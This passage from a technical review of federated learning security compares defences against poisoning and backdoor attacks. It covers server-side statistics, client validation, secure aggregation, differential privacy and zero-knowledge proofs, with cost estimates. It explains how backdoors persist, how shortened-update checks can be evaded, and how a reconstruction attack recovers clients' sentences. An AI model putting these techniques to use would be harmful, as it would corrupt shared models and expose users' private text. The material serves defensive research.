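In simulations with 1,000 to 34,000 clients, Shejwalkar and colleagues found that untargeted attacks at these shares reduced accuracy by at most one point if the server used Multi-Krum, the trimmed mean or a simple cap on the length of updates. They also ran training for 5,000 rounds with 0.1% of clients sending poisoned updates, to see whether small effects would add up. Accuracy did not fall with Multi-Krum or the trimmed mean, and it fell by less than 5% with the cap.

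Shejwalkar and colleagues go further and call even plain averaging highly robust, but their figures support this less well. With 0.01% malicious clients, accuracy fell from 86.6% to 82.9% on CIFAR-10 and from 85.4% to 76.4% on a dataset of shopping records. For FEMNIST, the paper reports a loss of ten points in one place and about two in another. These losses are calculated from the highest accuracy the model reached at any time during training, so a model that reached 83% and collapsed in the next round would still count as 83%. The attack on plain averaging used enormous updates, and Shejwalkar and colleagues note that the model stops learning as soon as the server picks a single malicious client. The operator could keep the earlier accuracy only by noticing the collapse and going back to an earlier model.

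The result on Stack Overflow data looks stronger. When 20% of users were malicious, the attack that Khan and colleagues tested seriously damaged a model trained with plain averaging. With few enough attackers it had no effect, though the paper gives the threshold as 5% in one sentence and 2% in another. The rare selection of malicious users can't fully explain this, because even if only 2% of users were malicious, 64% of rounds would include at least one. The server also used Adam, an optimiser that rescales the combined update and limits how far one round can move each parameter, which probably helped. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about servers that apply the average directly, without Adam.

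For phones, capping the length of updates seems enough against the untargeted attacks tested so far, and elaborate detectors add little. The argument doesn't apply to organisations, where one malicious hospital among ten is already 10% of the clients. Shejwalkar and colleagues consider such an attack unlikely, because hospitals and banks sign contracts and have professionals to maintain their software. They found tampering with training data harmless in this setting, even under plain averaging. But an intruder who gained control of a hospital's updates could do great harm, as the large hospitals in Malkani's tests did under some rules.

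### Backdoors with fewer attackers

Shejwalkar and colleagues did not test backdoors, and there is good reason to expect a different result for them. An untargeted attacker works against all the honest clients, whose updates pull the model back towards good answers in every round. A backdoor affects inputs that honest clients rarely or never have, so their training does little to correct it. The attacker also doesn't need to take part in most rounds. Bagdasaryan and colleagues needed only one round, although a cap on update length would have weakened their scaled update.

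Longer training between uploads doesn't seem to help against targeted attacks, though it does against untargeted ones. Zhang and colleagues found that it made most targeted attacks stronger, probably because the attacker has more steps to train the backdoor into the model without reducing its accuracy on ordinary inputs.

In the most relevant recent test, *Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) ran six backdoor attacks against plain averaging with no defence. They regard this as the normal case in practice because 11 of the 14 federated learning platforms they examined offered no protection against poisoning. The server picked 10 of 100 clients at random in each round. Between 1% and 10% of the clients were malicious, and these clients were not allowed to scale up their updates. Some clients trained less than others, and some uploads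 failed.

Random client selection alone makes poisoning much harder than it was in many earlier experiments, which placed a fixed number of attackers in every round. Chen and colleagues calculate that when ten of 100 clients are selected each round, an attacker would need to control about 70 of the 100 to have at least four malicious clients in 99% of rounds.

Under these conditions, several backdoors still worked well on CIFAR-10, film reviews and news articles. On tables of hospital and shopping records, most were weak or erratic, and adding more attackers didn't reliably make them stronger. One attack reached a high success rate on the shopping records, but the model's accuracy on ordinary inputs also collapsed, which any operator would notice. Chen and colleagues averaged success over the last tenth of training, because a backdoor can work in the final round and fail a few rounds earlier.

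Backdoors therefore remain a threat with far fewer attackers than the benchmark experiments assumed. But 1% is still 100 times the share that Shejwalkar and colleagues consider realistic for attackers who control the update. The simulation had only 100 clients, so it couldn't test a smaller share of attackers, such as 100,000 phones among a billion.

None of these tests compares server-side statistics with client-side validation. The 17 defences in the benchmark and the detectors that Khan and colleagues re-tested all run at the server, and Chen and colleagues tested only attacks. The closest evidence comes from the designers of validation schemes. Kabir and colleagues compared *FLShield* with four server-side defences, and Andreina and colleagues ran the *BaFFLe* test both at the server and on clients, but did not test any statistics over the updates. A fair comparison would need the same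 clients and attacks for both approaches, attackers who know how each test works, and validators who lie.

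## The cost of checking on phones and at the server

The simplest argument for checking at the server is that it uses fewer resources, but the figures only partly support this. The server already receives every update and runs in a data centre, while validation on clients' devices requires sending models back out to phones. However, most of the extra downloads come from particular validation schemes, and production servers don't keep the updates they would need to compare.

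### Downloads

In the main set-up of Zhao and colleagues, the server sends each of ten 3.67 MB sub-models to three validators, which adds 30 × 3.67 = 110.1 MB of traffic per round. Ten clients do all the testing, and each tests three sub-models. Sending the shared model to the 50 training clients takes 183.5 MB, so validation adds 60% to the downloads, or 30% to downloads and uploads combined.

These percentages don't depend on the size of the model. If the server averages $K$ updates in groups of $u$ and sends each sub-model to $e$ validators, it sends $eK/u$ models in addition to the usual $K$, so the ratio of extra models to usual ones is $e/u$, here 3/5. The total in megabytes is less certain, because Zhao and colleagues also describe the network as having about 2.7 million parameters. At four bytes per parameter, that would be 10.8 MB per model and 324 MB of extra traffic.

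Grouping reduces the amount of data the server has to send. Sending each update individually to three validators would increase downloads by 300%. If all 50 clients tested one another's updates, the server would have to send 2,450 models, or 9 GB, per round.

*BaFFLe* needs much more data per client. Each validator downloads about 20 earlier models of about 10 MB each, or 200 MB, so ten validators download 2 GB per round. Andreina and colleagues estimate that compression could reduce the 200 MB to 20 MB. A client that returns within 20 rounds only has to download the models it missed. That helped in their simulation, where each of the 100 clients took part about twice every 20 rounds, but most phones never return.

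In *FLShield*, the checking workload depends on how the server builds its representative models. If it builds one model per client and sends each to ten validators, it sends out 100 copies to check ten updates. Grouping similar updates at least halves that number. Kabir and colleagues recommend one model per client for small systems and grouping for large ones.

Client-side validation can work without most of this traffic. *FLShield* needs only one earlier model, whereas *BaFFLe* needs a long history of them. A phone that tests only the finished shared model needs no extra download if it is about to train that model anyway. Andreina and colleagues avoid the download this way by having clients test the new model at the start of the next round and return the verdict with their next update, which also saves an exchange of messages. However, a rejection then comes one round late, and the server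 must discard whatever clients trained from the rejected model.

Clients have to download extra data only when they test models they wouldn't otherwise receive, such as sub-models. But those are also the tests that can show which updates to reject.

### Computing and battery

To test a model, a phone only has to run it on some examples. Training also requires working backwards through the network to compute the gradient, which typically takes about twice as long as running the model. Training on an example therefore takes roughly as long as testing three models on it. A validator in Zhao and colleagues' scheme, with three sub-models to test, does about as much work as it would in one pass of training over the same data.

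In *BaFFLe*, clients made two training passes over their data, which took about as much computing as testing six models, but validators had to test more than 20. If a validator used all its data for both training and checking, checking would take over three times as much computing as training. Testing on a small sample solves this problem. *FLShield* limits the sample to 30 examples per class, so a validator needs at most 300 examples for ten classes. Kabir and colleagues set aside 30% of each client's data for testing and found that the smaller training set didn't hurt performance.

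Battery life is less of a concern, at least in the system that *Towards Federated Learning at Scale* (Bonawitz, Eichner and colleagues, 2019) describes. Google's software ran only while a phone was idle, charging and on unmetered wi-fi. Extra tests therefore use mains electricity and free data, but they also take up some of the limited time a phone is available. At 1 MB per second, a phone would need 200 seconds to download *BaFFLe*'s uncompressed history, while an entire round of training for Gboard's next-word model took two to three minutes.

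### Waiting for phones

Google's server chose a few hundred phones per round from the tens of thousands that might be available. Between 6% and 10% of the chosen phones dropped out, so the server typically selected 130% of the number it needed and ignored those that finished late. According to the supplement to *Towards Federated Learning at Scale*, 75% of sessions ended with an accepted upload, 22% finished too late, and 2% were interrupted.

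Missing verdicts are a bigger problem than missing updates, because a scheme may have only three validators for each model. If ten phones do the testing and each has a 10% chance of dropping out, all ten respond in only 35% of rounds. The server can invite spare validators, which increases downloads. It can also treat a missing verdict as approval, an option Andreina and colleagues mention for *BaFFLe*. A poisoned model is then more likely to pass when honest validators are slow.

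Slow phones can delay a round considerably. In *Papaya*, Huba, Nguyen and colleagues (2021) describe Meta's production system, which they tested on nearly 100 million Android phones. Some phones took more than 100 times as long to train as others. When the server waited for all 1,000 phones in a round, the round took 21 times as long as the average phone needed to train. If validators reported in a separate exchange, the server would have to wait for slow phones twice per round, although the second wait should be shorter because testing takes less time than training.

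Ignoring the slowest phones speeds up training but biases the model. In Meta's tests, it reduced the time for a million updates from 131 hours to 19. But the slowest phones often had the most examples, and for clients with the most data, the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, rose from 48 to 73. A server that ignored late verdicts could therefore lose those from the validators with the most test data.

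Meta solved this by abandoning rounds. Each phone trains and uploads at its own pace, and the server revises the model as soon as it has a set number of updates, giving less weight to those based on old versions of the model. Huba and colleagues found that this made training about five times faster and cut communication to about an eighth.

This makes both kinds of check harder. If 1,300 phones train at once and the server makes a new model after every 100 updates, the model changes about 13 times while an average phone trains, so a validator's verdict could be many versions out of date when it arrives. At the server, honest updates also differ more from one another because the phones started from different versions of the model.

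### How the server's work grows

The table shows roughly how the resources a round needs grow with the number of clients $n$, parameters $d$ and test examples $m$. The memory column covers only what the server has to keep of the clients' updates.

| Method | Work | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average | $nd$ | $d$ |
| Comparison with one reference, as in *FLTrust* | $nd$ | $d$ |
| Median or trimmed mean | $nd$ | $nd$ |
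| Distances between all pairs, as in Krum | $n^2d$ | $nd$ |
| Running each client's model on test data | $nmd$ | $d$ |

The last row differs from the figure that Raza and colleagues give for their own method, in which a trained detector examines each model's activations. They say that the work grows only with $n$ and call this the lowest possible growth rate. The work does double when the number of clients doubles, but it also grows with the size of the models and the test set, because the server has to run every client's model on the test data. In a simple network, each example takes about one multiplication per parameter, and convolutional networks need more because they reuse their parameters.

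Testing each client's model can be slower in practice than comparing all pairs, even though the work grows more slowly with the number of clients. With 1,000 test examples, the server runs each model 1,000 times. In a round with $n$ clients, comparing all pairs takes $(n-1)/2$ comparisons per client, so it is less work until $n$ reaches about 2,000.

If each update is 10 MB (2.5 million parameters at four bytes each), a server with 100 clients needs 1 GB of memory and makes 4,950 pairwise comparisons. At 100 billion multiplications per second, the comparisons take about 0.12 seconds. With 10,000 clients, the server needs 100 GB and makes about 50 million comparisons, which take 21 minutes at the same speed, or about 12 seconds on a machine a hundred times faster.

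Real rounds are usually closer to the smaller case. Bonawitz and colleagues found that a few hundred phones per round were enough for most models, with diminishing returns from adding more. Gboard's next-word model had about 1.4 million parameters and learned from 1.5 million users over 3,000 rounds, or about 500 users per round. Comparing all pairs of updates would have taken 2.8 GB of memory and less than two seconds per round. Zhao and colleagues' scheme, with three validators for each group of five, would have required sending 300 extra models per round. These would have added 1.7 GB of traffic per round and about 5 TB over the five days of training.

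### Comparing shortened updates

In very large rounds, the server can save work by comparing shorter versions of the updates. One way to shorten them is random projection. The server multiplies every update by the same random matrix $R$,

$$y_k = R\,\Delta_k ,$$

where $R$ has $d$ columns but only $h$ rows. If its entries are independent with mean zero and variance $1/h$, the squared distance between two shortened updates equals the original one on average. By the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma, keeping the squared distances between all pairs within a share $\varepsilon$ of their true values takes about

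$$h = \frac{4\ln n}{\varepsilon^2/2-\varepsilon^3/3}$$

numbers per update, however long the original is. For 10,000 clients and a tolerance of 20%, $h$ is about 2,126.

However, projecting the updates with a full random matrix takes $h$ multiplications for every parameter. With 10,000 clients, projection saves only a little over half of the total work, and with 100 clients it would take about 20 times as much work as comparing the original updates. A faster version randomly assigns the parameters to $h$ groups, gives each parameter a random sign and adds up each group, so the server handles each parameter only once.

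A simpler option is to compare a random sample of the parameters, as FLANDERS does with 500. Another is to examine a single layer, as CustodianFL does with a layer that holds 0.66% of one network's parameters. The table shows how long it would take to compare every pair of updates from 10,000 clients at 100 billion multiplications per second, not counting the time to shorten the updates.

| What the server compares | Numbers per client | Memory | Time |
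|---|---|---|---|
| Full updates | 2,500,000 | 100 GB | 21 minutes |
| Random projections | 2,126 | 85 MB | 1 second |
| Random sample of parameters | 500 | 20 MB | 0.25 seconds |
| One layer with 0.66% of parameters | 16,535 | 0.66 GB | 8 seconds |

Each shortcut makes some attacks harder to detect. Projection mixes parameters together, so the server can no longer test them one by one. In the earlier example with 10,000 parameters, an attacker moved one parameter by 40 standard deviations, which raised the squared distance by only 8%. A projection with a tolerance of 20% could hide that increase. An attacker who knows $R$ can also choose a change that the projection turns into zeros, so the server should draw a new matrix after the updates arrive.

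Checking a random sample of parameters can miss changes to a small part of the model. If an attacker alters 1,000 of the 2.5 million parameters, a random sample of 500 misses all of them 82% of the time. Checking only one layer misses poison in the others, although it improved detection in *BNGuard*.

Even with these shortcuts, the server has to keep the full updates so that it can average the accepted ones after the check.

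### Servers that keep no updates

Google's 2019 system adds each update to a running total as it arrives. The total takes up 10 MB whether it combines 100 updates or 10,000. For large rounds, several processes add up the updates of different phones and pass on only their totals. The server writes nothing from a round to permanent storage until it has combined all the updates. Bonawitz and colleagues say this improves security because there are no records of individual updates for an intruder in the data centre to steal.

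Meta's system works in a similar way. It queues arriving updates in memory, and parallel processes add them to partial totals. Huba and colleagues report that Apple's system combines updates in a separate offline service.

A server that keeps only a running total of the updates can't compare clients. It can't check whether the first update is unusual until the others arrive, and by then the total already includes it. To remove it later, the server would have to keep a copy. Medians and Krum also require the individual updates. For rounds of a few hundred phones, holding all the updates takes only a few gigabytes, so the main obstacle is privacy. The server could hold them in memory and delete them after each round, but an intruder would then have minutes instead of moments to copy them.

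Some server-side checks can work with running totals if the server can see individual updates. In *FLTrust*, the server could compute a client's trust score when its update arrives, add the weighted update to one total and the score to another, and divide the first total by the second at the end. A fixed cap on the length of updates and Raza and colleagues' detector, which uses a fixed threshold, also need only one update at a time. All of these checks need a reference or limit that the server sets in advance.

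The server could also compare only the updates that reach the same process. With 10,000 clients in groups of 100, this reduces the number of comparisons from 50 million to 495,000. But it would put honest clients with unusual data at a disadvantage. If the users of 20 of the 10,000 phones write in the same rare language, each of those phones has an 83% chance of being the only one of the 20 in its group.

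### Tests that phones already run

Production systems already have phones test models, although Gangwal and colleagues want defences to add no work for clients because phones and similar devices have limited resources. Google's server could alternate training with evaluation tasks, in which phones test a model on data they haven't used for training, and collect summaries of the results. Meta also divided each phone's data into parts for training, validation and testing. The claim that client-side checks can't scale is too strong, because the software to deliver models, run tests and collect results already exists.

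Using these tests as a defence still requires more than ordinary evaluation does. It needs a verdict in time to stop a poisoned model, and a median or a filter like *FLShield*'s to cope with false verdicts from phones. Google also uses an Android security feature to check that the phone and app are genuine. This makes poisoned updates and false verdicts harder to send, but it doesn't stop someone from feeding bad data to an unmodified phone.

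Testing less often would reduce the work. Gboard's 3,000 rounds took five days, so a test after every 100 rounds would mean 30 tests, one every four hours. If a model failed, the server would return to the last one that passed and lose up to four hours of training. Users would be unaffected, because Google doesn't show them predictions from a model still in training. But the test can't identify the attackers, so they could make every block of 100 rounds fail.

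Operators could also run a larger test before releasing a model. *PAPAYA Federated Analytics Stack* (2024) describes a system at Meta that collects statistics from thousands to billions of devices and usually gives analysts results within a day. That is fast enough for a final check, though far too slow for checking every round.

### Large language models

With large language models, clients often train only a small add-on called an adapter. In low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, the client leaves a $p \times p$ weight matrix unchanged and learns a correction $BA$, where $B$ is $p \times r$, $A$ is $r \times p$, and $r$ is much smaller than $p$. The client then trains $2pr$ parameters instead of $p^2$. With $p$ = 4,096 and $r$ = 8, it trains 65,536 parameters instead of 16.8 million.

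If clients add such corrections to two matrices in each of a model's 32 layers, each client sends 4.2 million parameters, or 8.4 MB at two bytes each. A full model with 7 billion parameters takes up 14 GB. Traffic is no longer a serious problem for either kind of check. The server can hold 100 adapters in 0.84 GB, and a validator that already has the full model downloads only 8.4 MB per test.

The computation needed for a test hardly falls, because the validator still has to run the whole model. Testing one adapter on 100 texts of 500 tokens (words or parts of words) takes about 350 trillion multiplications. Comparing all pairs of 100 adapters takes about 21 billion, so a single test takes as much computation as about 17,000 rounds of comparisons. Moving the test to the server doesn't reduce this computation. A hospital or laboratory with its own data centre may be able to run such tests,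 but most phones can't.

Two adapters can contain very different numbers and have exactly the same effect, because doubling every number in $B$ and halving every number in $A$ leaves the product $BA$ unchanged. The server should therefore compare the products. It can do so without writing out the full matrices, using about $r$ times as much computing as comparing $A$ and $B$ directly. With $r$ = 8, comparing all 100 adapters would still take about 2,000 times less computing than testing one of them.

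## What the server must be allowed to see

Even if a server has the resources to store and compare individual updates, clients may have good reasons to keep them hidden. Secure aggregation lets clients reveal only the sum of their updates, which is enough for ordinary training but prevents the server from comparing the individual updates.

### Masks that cancel

*Practical Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning on User-Held Data* (Bonawitz, Ivanov and colleagues, 2016) presents a secure aggregation protocol for phones. Each pair of clients agrees on a random number, called a mask. One client adds the mask to its update and the other subtracts it from its own, so the masks cancel when the server adds up the messages.

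Suppose clients A, B and C want to send 2, 3 and 4. All arithmetic wraps around at 100, so 109 counts as 9 and −86 counts as 14. A and B share the mask 50, A and C share 20, and B and C share 70.

| Client | Update | Masks | Message to the server |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | +50, +20 | 72 |
| B | 3 | −50, +70 | 23 |
| C | 4 | −20, −70 | 14 |
| Sum | 9 | 0 | 109, which counts as 9 |

The server learns only that the updates add up to 9. Each mask is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 99, so C's message of 14 could hide any update. In a real system, clients use a separate mask for each parameter and a much larger range of numbers.

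An outlier test on 72, 23 and 14 would only compare random numbers. The server can't run the test on the sum either, because the test needs several values to compare and the sum is only one. If C were malicious and sent 40 instead of 4, the sum would be 45, the same as if three honest clients had each sent 15. The server might notice that 45 is unusual compared with earlier rounds, but it couldn't tell which client to exclude. Leaving out C's message wouldn't work, because the other two add up to 95, which still includes the masks they share with C.

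Clients that drop out cause the same problem. Clients therefore give one another pieces of the secrets behind their masks, so that if one drops out, enough of the others can together reveal its masks. If C drops out, the server learns that C's masks were 20 and 70, subtracts them from 95 and gets 5, the correct sum for A and B. But if C's message was only late, the server could use the same masks to recover C's update of 4. To prevent this, each client also adds a private mask. For any one client, the others reveal either the shared masks or the private one, but never both.

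With 1,024 clients and about a million parameters, each client sends 1.73 times as much data as it would without masking. The protocol still works if a third of the clients drop out. Larger rounds are harder because every pair of clients needs a mask, and 1,000 clients form 499,500 pairs. *LightSecAgg* (2021) identifies rebuilding the masks of clients that drop out as a major bottleneck. *DisAgg* (2026) describes a newer version in which each client shares masks with only a few others, so the server's workload for $n$ clients grows roughly as $n \log n$ instead of $n^2$.

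### What updates reveal

Bonawitz and colleagues give an example of what a single update can reveal. Many language models have parameters for each word that change only if the client's text contains that word, so a server that sees the update can list the words a person recently typed. If the server sees only the sum of many clients' updates, it learns only that someone in the group typed those words.

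More recent attacks recover whole sentences, even from sums. Shrikanth, Dambalkar and colleagues (2026), in *Stealing Exact Training Data from Other Clients during Federated Learning*, consider an attacker who is an ordinary client. This client receives the shared model before and after a round, calculates the combined update from the difference and subtracts its own contribution. It then

1. lists the words whose parameters changed,
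2. builds candidate sentences from those words, guided by the update and by how natural the model finds each sentence,
3. computes the gradient that each candidate would have produced and keeps the candidates whose gradients are present in the combined update, and
4. subtracts the gradients of the recovered sentences, which makes the remaining ones easier to find, and repeats the process.

In one test, four clients each trained on 32 short sentences from film reviews. The attacker recovered 100 of the 128 sentences word for word and produced no false ones. The first pass found 51, and repeating the process found 49 more.

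Larger sums protect clients better. With 512 sentences in the sum, the attacker recovered 41% to 43% of them, and with far more text it recovered almost none. Long texts also led to mistakes, and a third of the sentences the attack reported from emails of up to 96 tokens were wrong. The attack works best on one family of model architectures and is less precise on others.

These results show that secure aggregation doesn't guarantee privacy, but they also support hiding single updates. One client's update is the smallest possible sum, so it is an easier target than the sums attacked in these tests. A server can exploit this while following the protocol. *TIGER* (2026) studies such an "honest-but-curious" server, which tries to infer clients' data from the updates. A server that also alters the model it sends out can extract more, but clients who inspect the model may notice. The concern extends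 to hospitals, and *Secure Aggregation for Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning on Clinical EEG Data* (2026) applies secure aggregation to recordings of brain activity.

### Judging only the combined model

In *BaFFLe*, clients vote on the finished shared model, and a central argument for this method is that it works with secure aggregation. Andreina and colleagues point out that neither the server nor the validators need to see individual updates, whereas defences that measure similarity between updates can't work with secure aggregation.

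In exchange, they accept that the server can't stop a poisoned update from entering the sum and can only detect the damage afterwards. The server then has to discard the whole round without learning who caused the damage, so the same attacker can spoil another round.

If clients return often, the server could narrow down which ones are malicious, because secure aggregation doesn't hide who took part. Suppose 10 of 100 clients always send poisoned updates, each round has ten contributors, and the votes are always right. Every round that includes a malicious client fails, while an honest client's rounds fail 63% of the time, so an honest client has about a 1% chance of ten failures in a row. This would work for hospitals, but not for phones that take part once.

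*BaFFLe* also gives clients more information than ordinary training does. A phone that takes part in one round normally receives one model, which isn't enough to calculate a combined update. A *BaFFLe* validator receives about 20 successive models, and the difference between each model and the next is the combined update for that round. In the experiments, each combined update came from only ten clients. The attack by Shrikanth and colleagues needs this kind of information, so voting on the combined model hides individual updates but can make the combined ones easier to exploit.

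### Checking updates that stay hidden

Other methods are designed to restore some of the server's ability to check individual clients. They differ in what they can compare and whom clients have to trust.

| Method | Can compare clients | Can identify the culprit | Depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vote on the combined model | No | No | Mostly honest validators |
| Proof that an update is within a limit | No | Yes | A suitable limit |
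| Check by other clients | No | Yes | Under a third of clients being malicious |
| Multi-party computation | Yes | Yes | Servers that don't collude |
| Sums of small groups | Only groups | Only the group | Groups large enough to hide members |
| Trusted hardware | Yes | Yes | The chip's security |

In *RoFL* (Lycklama, Burkhalter and colleagues, 2021), each client attaches a zero-knowledge proof to its masked update. The proof shows that the update is within a norm bound without revealing the update. The bound limits either the update's length or the size of each parameter.

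The client first commits to its parameters cryptographically, so it can't change them later and the server can add up the commitments without opening them. It then proves that each parameter is within the allowed range. To limit the update's length, it also commits to the squares of the parameters and proves that their sum is small enough. The limit on each parameter is still necessary because the arithmetic wraps around. If it wraps at 100, for example, a parameter of 10 has a square of 100, which counts as zero, so a large update could appear to have zero length.

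A norm bound stops the crudest backdoor attacks. In tests without one, a single client planted a backdoor in one round by multiplying its update by 30 on handwritten digits and by 100 on CIFAR-10. The bound prevented this, even when the attacker adapted to it. With a tight bound, an attacker who took part in every round also could not make the model read ordinary sevens as ones. The tight bound was much less effective against backdoors on rare inputs, such as sevens written in the European style.

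Proofs for large models require a lot of computing time and data. For 8,192 parameters, a client needed 5.5 seconds to create a proof and the server needed 0.57 seconds to check it, both on a machine with 16 virtual processors. The commitments and proof were about 1.6 MB, compared with 33 KB for the plain parameters at four bytes each. If time and data size grow in proportion to the model, a client training Gboard's next-word model, with 1.4 million parameters, would need 16 minutes on the same machine and would upload 270 MB. Checking 500 clients would take the server more than 13 hours per round.

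Lycklama and colleagues reduce this overhead by checking a random sample of parameters, which the server chooses after the clients have committed to their updates. If 1,000 parameters exceed the limit and the server checks 1% of all parameters, the probability that it misses all of them is 0.00004. But it would miss a single excessive parameter 99% of the time. Sampling works only for limits on individual parameters. It doesn't work for a limit on the sum of their squares, because one huge unchecked value could make the sum wrap around to a small number. The server can also check the proofs while clients train in the next round, and go back a round if a proof fails.

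*EIFFeL* (Roy Chowdhury, Guo and colleagues, 2021) has clients check one another's hidden updates. Each client splits its update into shares and sends one to every other client. A few shares reveal nothing about the update, but enough of them can be combined to reconstruct it. The clients use their shares to verify a proof that the update satisfies a public rule. The server removes updates that fail, so an attacker can't ruin a whole round with one bad update, which is possible in *BaFFLe*.

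The method tolerates up to 32 malicious clients among 100. With 10, a model that recognizes handwritten digits became as accurate as one trained without an attack, and each round took 2.4 seconds. Traffic would be a problem for larger models because each share is as long as the update. For the network with 1,663,370 parameters that McMahan and colleagues trained, each client would upload at least 660 MB per round to send shares to the other 99.

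A rule for checking hidden updates can use only public information and one client's update at a time. It can limit the update's length or require it to resemble a reference that the server publishes, but it can't compute a median or compare two hidden updates. Attackers also know the rule and can test their updates against it before sending them.

Roy Chowdhury and colleagues guarantee that the server accepts every honest update, but they assume that honest updates satisfy the rule. They argue that a client can find out in advance that its update would fail, and then has no reason to take part. A phone whose user writes in a rare language might therefore drop out without the server recording a false positive.

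### Comparing updates out of the operator's sight

The private version of *FLAME* can still compare clients' updates because it runs its filter under multi-party computation. Each client splits every number in its update into two random-looking shares and sends one to each of two servers. For example, if arithmetic wraps at 100, a client could split 4 into 61 and 43. Neither server can recover the update alone, but together they can run the filter on their shares.

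Each server can add its own shares without exchanging messages, but multiplication generally requires the servers to communicate. Comparing all pairs of 100 updates with 2.5 million parameters each takes about 12 billion multiplications. Andreina and colleagues, who call *FLAME* by its earlier name, FLguard, say its private version requires considerable and burdensome changes to federated learning.

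The two servers also must not collude. Roy Chowdhury and colleagues consider this unrealistic for a company that trains a model on its own users' data, because an independent organisation would have to do half of the computing for a model it doesn't need. A group of hospitals might find it easier to choose two institutions they all trust.

A simpler option is to run secure aggregation in small groups and compare the groups' sums. *SAFELearning* (2021) does this with random subgroups to look for backdoors. Google's 2019 production system could also run secure aggregation within groups of phones, so the server saw a total for each group.

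Grouping makes attackers harder to detect. Suppose honest values of a parameter have a standard deviation of $\sigma$ and an attacker's value lies $a$ away from their mean. In a group of $g$ clients, the attacker shifts the group's average by $a/g$, while averages of honest groups vary with a standard deviation of $\sigma/\sqrt g$. The attacker's group is therefore

$$\frac{a/g}{\sigma/\sqrt g} = \frac{a}{\sigma\sqrt g}$$

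standard deviations from the mean. An attacker who is 10 standard deviations out alone is 5 out in a group of four and only 1 out in a group of 100.

Smaller groups protect privacy less. In the film-review test, Shrikanth and colleagues recovered 78% of the sentences from the combined update of four clients. Rejecting whole groups also wastes honest updates. If 10 of 100 clients are malicious and the server forms random groups of four, about 35% of the groups contain an attacker. Rejecting those groups would discard about 25 of the 90 honest updates.

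Trusted hardware avoids this trade-off. The server runs the check in a secure enclave, so the server's operator can't read the updates. The processor signs a statement identifying the program in the enclave, and phones encrypt their updates so that only this program can read them. The program can use any of the usual statistics, discard suspicious updates and release only the combined result.

Clients then have to trust the chip's maker instead of the operator. Researchers have repeatedly extracted secrets from enclaves by measuring timing or memory use, and the operator has physical access to the machine. The signed statement helps only if someone has inspected the program it identifies.

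Meta's Papaya system already uses an enclave for secure aggregation, but the enclave handles only the masks. To compare clients' updates, the enclave would have to receive every update in full.

### How privacy noise affects detection

Differential privacy limits how much one client's data can change the trained model. The usual method shortens updates that exceed a set length and adds random noise in proportion to that length. Noise also seems effective against reconstruction. In the film-review test, every level of noise that Shrikanth and colleagues tried reduced recovered sentences from 100 to zero. Shortening the updates without adding noise had no effect.

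If the server adds the noise after combining the updates, it can still check the original ones, so detection doesn't suffer. But clients who don't trust the server have to add noise before uploading, which also hides attackers. In the earlier example with 10,000 parameters, an attacker moved one parameter by 2, or 40 standard deviations. If every client adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.5, the same change is only 4 standard deviations. Ten clients send 100,000 numbers between them, and about six of those would be at least that far from the mean by chance.

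Secure aggregation reduces the noise that each client has to add. If 100 clients add independent noise, each client's noise needs only a tenth of the standard deviation required in the sum. But this smaller amount protects clients only if the server never sees their updates separately. If the server inspected individual updates, each client would have to add ten times as much noise to get the same protection.

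Differential privacy can also limit poisoning. In its simplest form, it lets one client change the probability of any result by a factor of at most $e^\varepsilon$, where a smaller $\varepsilon$ means stronger privacy. For $k$ clients acting together, the limit is $e^{k\varepsilon}$. With $\varepsilon = 1$, the limit is about 2.7 for one attacker and about 22,000 for ten. Even the limit for one attacker holds only if someone enforces the maximum update length, because a malicious client won't shorten its own update. With secure aggregation, enforcing that maximum would require a proof such as *RoFL*'s.

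### Proving that the server ran the check

Clients that let the server see their updates also have to trust it to apply the check fairly. A server could skip the check to save money or exclude a hospital for commercial reasons. CustodianFL uses a zero-knowledge proof to show that the server ran its two-stage filter correctly, without revealing the clients' models or the filter's thresholds.

Han and colleagues first convert the filter into additions and multiplications of whole numbers. For harder operations, the server computes the answer separately and proves only that it is correct. To show that 7 is the square root of 50, rounded down, it proves that $7^2 \leq 50 \leq 8^2$. To show that two $n \times n$ matrices $A$ and $B$ have the product $C$, it uses a random vector $v$ and proves that

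$$A(Bv) = Cv .$$

This takes about $3n^2$ multiplications instead of $n^3$, or 3 million instead of a billion for $n = 1{,}000$. A wrong product is very unlikely to pass.

The proof is 128 bytes, and a client can check it in 3 milliseconds. Creating it took the server 33 seconds for a small image network and 100 seconds for a larger one, on a machine with 16 processors. These times cover only the second-to-last layer, which holds 0.66% of the small network's parameters. If the time grew in proportion to the number of parameters, a proof for the whole small network would take about 83 minutes. This is a serious limitation because the version of CustodianFL for attackers who adapt to the defence examines complete models.

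A proof of this kind is useful only if it covers the models that clients actually sent. Otherwise, a dishonest server could run the filter correctly on invented models. Clients could prevent this by publishing a cryptographic fingerprint of each model, but the server would then also have to prove that its inputs match the fingerprints, which takes more time. If the thresholds are secret, the server could also choose them to exclude a particular client, unless it had to commit to them before the round. Even a valid proof doesn't hide updates from the server or stop a backdoor that the filter misses.

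*End-to-End Verifiable and Robust Federated Learning* (2026) reduces the computation needed for proofs by building the detector only from operations that are easy to prove, such as linear calculations and comparisons. The detector's accuracy was 100% under five of six attacks. Under the sixth, it fell from about 91% with 10% malicious clients to about 81% with 40%.
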